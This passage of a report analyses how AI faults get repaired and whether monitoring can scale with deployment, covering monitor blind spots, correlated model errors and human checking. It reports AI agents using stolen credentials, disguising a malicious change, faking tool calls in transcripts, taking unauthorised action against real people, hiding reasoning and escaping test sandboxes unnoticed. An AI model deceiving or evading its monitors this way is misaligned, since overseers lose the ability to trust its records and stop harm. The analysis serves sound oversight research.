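Restrictions are faster than repairs, but they can fail if they are too narrow. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on the day a car drove into floodwater, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. A month later, a storm in Atlanta caused floods before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert, according to The Next Web, and another car got stuck. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta and three Texas cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo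 Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. It had already paused service in San Antonio, where the first car had entered the water. Stopping service in a whole city is costly, but it doesn't depend on predicting where the water will be.

### Checking that a repair works

A repair may cover only the cases that engineers know about, as Waymo's difficulties with closed lanes illustrate. If engineers correct the assistant's answers about gift cards, it may still give the wrong rule for vouchers.

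Random checks are a slow way to find out whether a fix has worked. By the rule of three, reviewers need about 300,000 random checks without a failure to be 95% confident that the refund fault's rate has fallen at least tenfold. At 10,000 checks a day, that takes a month. Testing the known example is much quicker. If one in ten conversations about gift cards used to go wrong, 300 new ones without a mistake support the same conclusion for gift cards, but not for vouchers.

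Updates can also introduce new faults, as Waymo's did in September 2025. Companies therefore often install an update in a few copies first and watch for problems. This limits the damage from a bad update, but it leaves the old fault in the other copies for longer. Returning to an earlier version avoids the risk of an untested change, but it brings back any faults the newer version had corrected.

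### Copies that the provider can't reach

A provider can repair every copy at once only if it controls them all. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. If somebody finds a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't replace the copies that other people run, and it has no logs of what those copies have done. Each operator has to hear about the fault, decide to update and install the corrected version. An operator with a thousand copies can still repair them together, so the effort grows with the number of operators, not the number of copies.

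A few operators who never update can do a lot of harm. Suppose that operators who account for 90% of a model's use install a repair immediately and the rest never do. A fault that used to mislead 100 people a day will still mislead 10 a day, or 3,650 over a year. That is more than the 3,300 people the refund fault misled before its repair. Some operators may want the faulty version. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software has no reason to replace it with one that refuses.

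Similar gaps exist when a provider hosts several versions of a model. Businesses often stay on an old version so that their products don't change unexpectedly. The provider can switch the old version off, but this may break products that depend on it. If the provider repairs only the newest version, users of older versions still have the fault. Ordinary software has this problem too. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security repairs that programmers have made in a project's main code but not in the released versions that people use.

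A published repair can increase the risk for anyone who hasn't installed it, because it may help attackers find the weakness. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which leaves less time to install repairs. If attackers do this to an AI model, the fault rate could rise in unrepaired copies as it falls in the rest.

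Some faults are in an agent's memory rather than in the model. Suppose an agent has wrongly noted that customers can't return anything they bought with a gift card. Correcting the model doesn't remove that note. If a million agents each keep their own notes, the provider has a million memories to search. Software could do this, but the same mistake can be worded in many ways, and customers may keep the files on their own computers. If agents share files, a single uncorrected note can also mislead agents that the provider has already reset.

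### When findings outrun repairs

Even a provider that controls every copy needs people to make the repairs. Suppose reviewers find 10 faults a week and engineers repair 8. After a year, 104 faults are waiting, and a new one waits 13 weeks. If the provider doubles its reviewers and they find 20 faults a week, 624 are waiting after a year, and a new one waits 78 weeks. The engineers have repaired 416 faults in both cases. The extra reviewers reduce harm only if the engineers use the longer list to pick more serious faults to repair, or if the provider restricts the affected uses in the meantime.

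Software security already has such a backlog. NIST (2026), which runs the main American database of known software vulnerabilities, reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff add details such as severity scores, which help organisations decide what to repair first. In 2025 they processed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell further behind. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every submission and began to focus on the most critical ones.

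AI tools have moved the bottleneck from finding vulnerabilities to checking and repairing them. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 to the projects' maintainers, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted only 97 confirmed repairs. That share, about 6%, will probably rise because some of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

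Bad reports use up the same people's time. A Linux Foundation survey found that low-quality AI submissions affect large projects most and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). The people who send reports can take on some of the work. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

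Large companies have been able to speed up their repairs. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

An AI provider is in some ways better placed than the open-source maintainers. Their vulnerabilities are spread across many programs that must each be repaired separately, whereas a provider's findings concern a few models. A thousand complaints may describe one fault, and one round of training may correct several faults. If there are still too many to repair at once, the provider can restrict the most dangerous uses first and lift each restriction once the repair passes its tests.

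## Can monitoring grow as fast as deployment?

A company can find most shared faults with a fixed number of checks, but it has to check every irreversible action an agent takes, such as a payment. That checking has to grow with use. Human reviewers take time to hire and train. AI monitors are easier to add, but ten of them may catch little that one missed.

### How fast deployment is growing

Three of the figures for the growth of deployment convert to yearly rates as follows:

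| Measure | Period | Change | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that customers send directly to Google's models | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 7 billion to nearly 32 billion a minute | 4.6-fold |
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | About the same year | Up 54% | 1.5-fold |
| Share of agents' tools that take actions | November 2024 to February 2026 | 27% to 65% | 2-fold |

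At 4.6-fold a year, token use would grow nearly 100-fold in three years, while at 1.54-fold a year, the number of users would grow less than fourfold. A company that expanded its monitoring in line with its number of users could therefore fall far behind. Tokens are the better guide because a reviewer has to read what an agent wrote, and longer tasks take longer to read.

The figures for tools come from Srikumar and Nguyen. If agents' use of tools grew as fast as Google's traffic while the share of tools that take actions doubled, the number of actions would grow about ninefold a year. That pace can't last, because the share was already 65% in February 2026 and can grow by at most another factor of 1.5 before it reaches 100%.

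### What is known about detection capacity

OpenAI uses AI software to review nearly all the work of its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic was unmonitored, mostly in custom or local set-ups. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reported that the system had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. That delay still allows a fault to be discovered, but it is too long to stop a payment.

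Coverage is therefore above 99.9%, but the share of harmful actions that the system catches is unknown. It flagged every incident that employees had reported, plus some that nobody had. But employees may report only the obvious cases, so this doesn't show how well the system catches less obvious ones. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet measure with confidence how much the system misses in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK. The figures cover only OpenAI's own agents, not its customers' agents.

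People read far fewer transcripts. At Anthropic, they read about 50 of the 100,000 internal transcripts that monitors flag each week. If the number of flags grew 4.6-fold a year and people kept reading the same share, they would read 230 a week after one year and nearly 5,000 after three. At an hour per transcript, the third-year workload would require about 120 full-time staff. A large AI company could afford this, but probably not another hundredfold increase over the following three years.

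Public institutes measure their work by the number of models they study rather than the number of interactions users have with them. The UK's AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The workload depends on how many models companies release and how many abilities need testing, so it doesn't have to rise with the number of users.

An institute's testing capacity can also shrink. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its agents took unauthorised action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluation work could resume around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. How much AISI can test therefore now depends partly on how much it can monitor.

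Each of these figures describes a single date or period, so none gives a growth rate to compare with Google's. Incident counts are not a reliable substitute, because they also depend on how readily people report incidents. The closest comparison is NIST's database of software vulnerabilities, whose staff could not keep up with submissions that grew by an average of 29% a year. Human reviewers are therefore unlikely to keep up with growth of 4.6-fold a year unless software does most of the reviewing.

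Several specialists believe that oversight is already falling behind. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing advanced systems. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a similar argument about detecting a loss of control. Both compare oversight with what AI systems can do, not with how much people use them. A company could have enough monitors for its traffic and still have new agents that are too capable for those monitors to oversee.

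### Cheaper monitors and longer tasks

The supply of AI monitors can grow with computing power, and the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that it was falling about 13-fold a year. If this applies to monitors and traffic grows 4.6-fold a year, the cost of checking all traffic with a monitor of fixed ability falls by nearly two-thirds each year. A fixed budget that covers 1% of traffic today would cover 8% after two years and all of it in less than five.

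This calculation allows for longer tasks if the work of checking is proportional to the number of tokens, but sometimes the work rises faster. A harmful plan may consist of steps that look innocent separately, so a monitor has to compare them. If it compares every step with every earlier one, a task that is twice as long takes about four times as much work to check. Contact between agents adds more comparisons. The 1,200 agents on the July message board could have formed about 720,000 pairs, although a monitor with good records would need to examine only the pairs that exchanged messages.

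Records cost money too, and they may be incomplete. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new customers, where the data is spread among companies that don't share it. In network security, sampling partly solved the cost problem, for instance by recording one packet of data in 1,000, but it helps only with discovery, not interception.

A more serious difficulty is that a monitor of fixed ability may be too weak for next year's agents. METR tested this by giving agents a hidden task alongside an ordinary one and having another model look for signs of the hidden task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that detection accuracy depended on how strong the agent was relative to the monitor. A model whose price has fallen 13-fold in a year may now be cheap enough to read everything, but it may still miss much of what a new agent does.

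AISI describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical. The monitor then has to improve along with the agent, so a company can't get the full 13-fold saving. Monitoring will instead cost a roughly constant share of what the agents cost to run. This is affordable if the share is small, like the 1% or so that Anthropic's classifiers add. A company that charges for use can also pay for the extra monitoring from the income that growing use brings in.

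### The work behind METR's investigation

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much work it takes to understand a large incident, even with AI assistance. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the messages and files from the board.

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each and about 65 working years for all of them. OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that rate, software could read every transcript once in less than seven minutes.

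METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid access to a model), or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free. If costs fell 13-fold in a year, the same work would then cost about $31,000.

The reading was fast, but the results were hard to check. The investigators' AI agents, which often directed teams of other agents, wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis. Much of it was difficult to follow, and it often didn't highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice some of these errors for a while. They checked samples by hand, but largely had to rely on agents they called "often-unreliable".

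METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. It also says that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

In one case, a second check made an error worse. During the attack, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. An analysis agent summarised this without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

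The analysis agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents on the board. METR found no specific evidence that they had lied to the investigators, but could not rule it out.

The records weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their tool calls, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But if an agent faked its calls well, it would deceive every monitor that relied on the transcript, however many there were.

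### Why more monitors may not catch more

Suppose each of three monitors misses 10% of harmful actions, and an alarm from any one of them is enough to stop an action. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points are a shared blind spot, meaning harmful actions that none of the monitors can recognise. If m is the share that each monitor misses and s is the shared blind spot, then k monitors together miss

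s + (1 − s) × ((m − s)/(1 − s))ᵏ.

The second term quickly shrinks towards zero as monitors are added, but the first never changes:

| Number of monitors | Missed if independent | Missed with a shared blind spot of 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.04% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.001% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 8% |

As with the three cooling pumps, most of the failures share a cause. Each extra monitor also adds its own false alarms, so a company could pay for a thousand monitors and get many more alarms but hardly any more protection.

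#### How similar are the mistakes of different models?

Using models from different companies should make a shared blind spot smaller. Several studies have measured how much models' mistakes differ. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models answered more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. If each model had independently been right half the time, there would almost certainly not have been even one question that they all missed. On some of these questions, all the models chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may have been wrong on a few of the 160, in which case the models were right.

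Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used larger collections of answers. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

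The 60% figure can't go directly into the formula for monitors. A monitor that only decides between "harmful" and "harmless" can be wrong about an action in only one way, so two monitors that are both wrong about it always agree. The relevant figure is how often both are wrong about the same action.

A hiring experiment in the same paper is closer to the monitoring problem. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected model, about 20% got none, as would be expected with only five or six independent firms. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for every job, so shared error probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

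Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. For yes-or-no verdicts, the measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would have. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that are always right or wrong together. In the table above, two independent monitors would agree on 82% of harmful actions. Two with the shared blind spot agree on 96%, so κ is 0.78.

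Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, buying a second monitor from another company will help less as both companies' models improve.

They also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

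Both 2025 papers tested models that are now outdated, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Monitors that read an agent's transcript may have more or less in common than those models did. Goel and colleagues also note that their results are correlations and don't show that similarity causes the judges' bias.

Researchers have continued to find that judges' verdicts are correlated. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. By the formula for effective sample size, nine judges are worth two independent ones if the correlation between their verdicts is about 0.44. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise the effective number to no more than about 2.3.

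#### Monitors that see different evidence

A monitor that uses different evidence may help more than another model reading the same transcript. An agent can fake its record of a command but may be unable to change what another company's server received. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack from its own security data before OpenAI knew about it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring for its internal agents. Probes check a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer and investigating agents look into possible problems, and people respond. The probes could catch something that doesn't appear in the transcript. But if each layer checks only what the previous layer flagged, as in two-stage checking, anything the probes miss never reaches the later layers.

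### Are agents becoming harder to monitor?

Most AI monitors read an agent's actions, its *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes down as it works), or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than those given only actions, and that longer reasoning usually made misbehaviour easier to detect. This advantage depends on agents continuing to write down their reasoning.

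In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI) predicted that oversight would become harder, based partly on 25 expert interviews. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results:

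- *Reasoning without writing it down.* OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes.
- *Control over written reasoning.* Newer models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to. They still found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words, and the test doesn't show how often models do it in real use.
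- *Escaping unnoticed.* Models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its safeguards. A newer model, from a developer that AISI did not name, scored 32%. The 45% also depends on both how well the model escapes and how well it avoids notice, so it isn't the monitor's miss rate. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

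When monitors miss a larger share of harmful actions as use grows, the two increases multiply. If use grows 4.6-fold and that share triples, about 14 times as many harmful actions get through, even if the company still checks every action.

OpenAI also concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some common training methods can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect indicators. According to the Chinese report, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

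### Do people have to make the final check?

If AI monitors share blind spots and agents are getting better at evading monitoring, humans may have to check the monitors' work. People disagree about whether this need for human checking will permanently limit how far monitoring can grow.

Passi and Singh argue that AI agents will always need human oversight, because some failures are bound to occur when an agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions. Better agents fail less often, but they also make people complacent and less likely to notice the failures that remain. To oversee an agent effectively, a person has to know what it can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have time to intervene, so an approval button is not enough. But if people have to review every action, agents lose much of their value.

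Expert judgement is also harder to expand than computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when a monitor flags a bank's agent for rejecting a customer, a reviewer has to decide whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory. That takes knowledge of banking, not just practice in sorting alerts.

Schwettmann (2025) takes the opposite view in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, arguing that specialised AI agents, trained on large amounts of safety data, can oversee other AI systems at whatever scale they operate. Schwettmann works at Transluce, which builds such tools. One of them turns a vague description, such as "sycophancy", into a detailed procedure for recognising the behaviour in transcripts. Experts can correct the procedure before software applies it. Other agents then search for situations that trigger the behaviour, including rare ones.

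In this approach, people check definitions instead of individual transcripts, so their work grows with the number of behaviours they want to detect, not with the number of interactions. But the talk describes tools and early examples, and doesn't measure whether oversight has kept up with growing deployment.

Goel and colleagues provide some evidence that a less capable model can help supervise a stronger one. They trained large models on answers from smaller ones already trained on the task. The large models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The improvement was greatest when the two models made different mistakes, so the method may become less useful if models continue to grow more alike.

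The two positions are closer than they look, because people can check a monitor without checking every action. Checking random actions would be impractical. If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor misses 8% of harmful actions, people would need to read about 37 million random actions for a 95% chance of finding a miss. They would need only 36 if they tested the monitor on actions they already knew were harmful. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looked for cheating in its tests. Staff compared the monitor's results with examples they had found by hand, and treated its count as a minimum.

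The number of known examples people need depends on the aim. By the rule of three, it takes 60 examples without a miss to show that a monitor misses at most 5% of harmful actions. That number doesn't depend on the volume of traffic, so human work can stay constant if the aim is a constant risk per action. To keep the total number of missed actions constant when use grows tenfold, the miss rate has to fall to 0.5%, which takes 600 examples to show. If use grows tenfold again, it takes 6,000.

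New models add to this work. Kim and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge against known answers separately for each model it judges, because its errors depend on which model that is. A company with 5 monitors and 20 versions of its agents would have 100 pairs of monitor and agent to test. With 600 examples per pair, it would have to compare 60,000 verdicts with the known answers, although it could reuse the same examples.

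Human checkers also make mistakes, especially when the work is repetitive, as in Anthropic's approval experiment. Carefully checking a few hundred examples is a better use of people's time than approving thousands of routine actions, and their mistakes are more likely to differ from the monitors' mistakes.

Software can produce test examples much faster than people, but someone still has to judge whether the examples resemble real attacks. If the model that writes them has the same blind spot as the monitor, the test may leave out the cases the monitor would miss.
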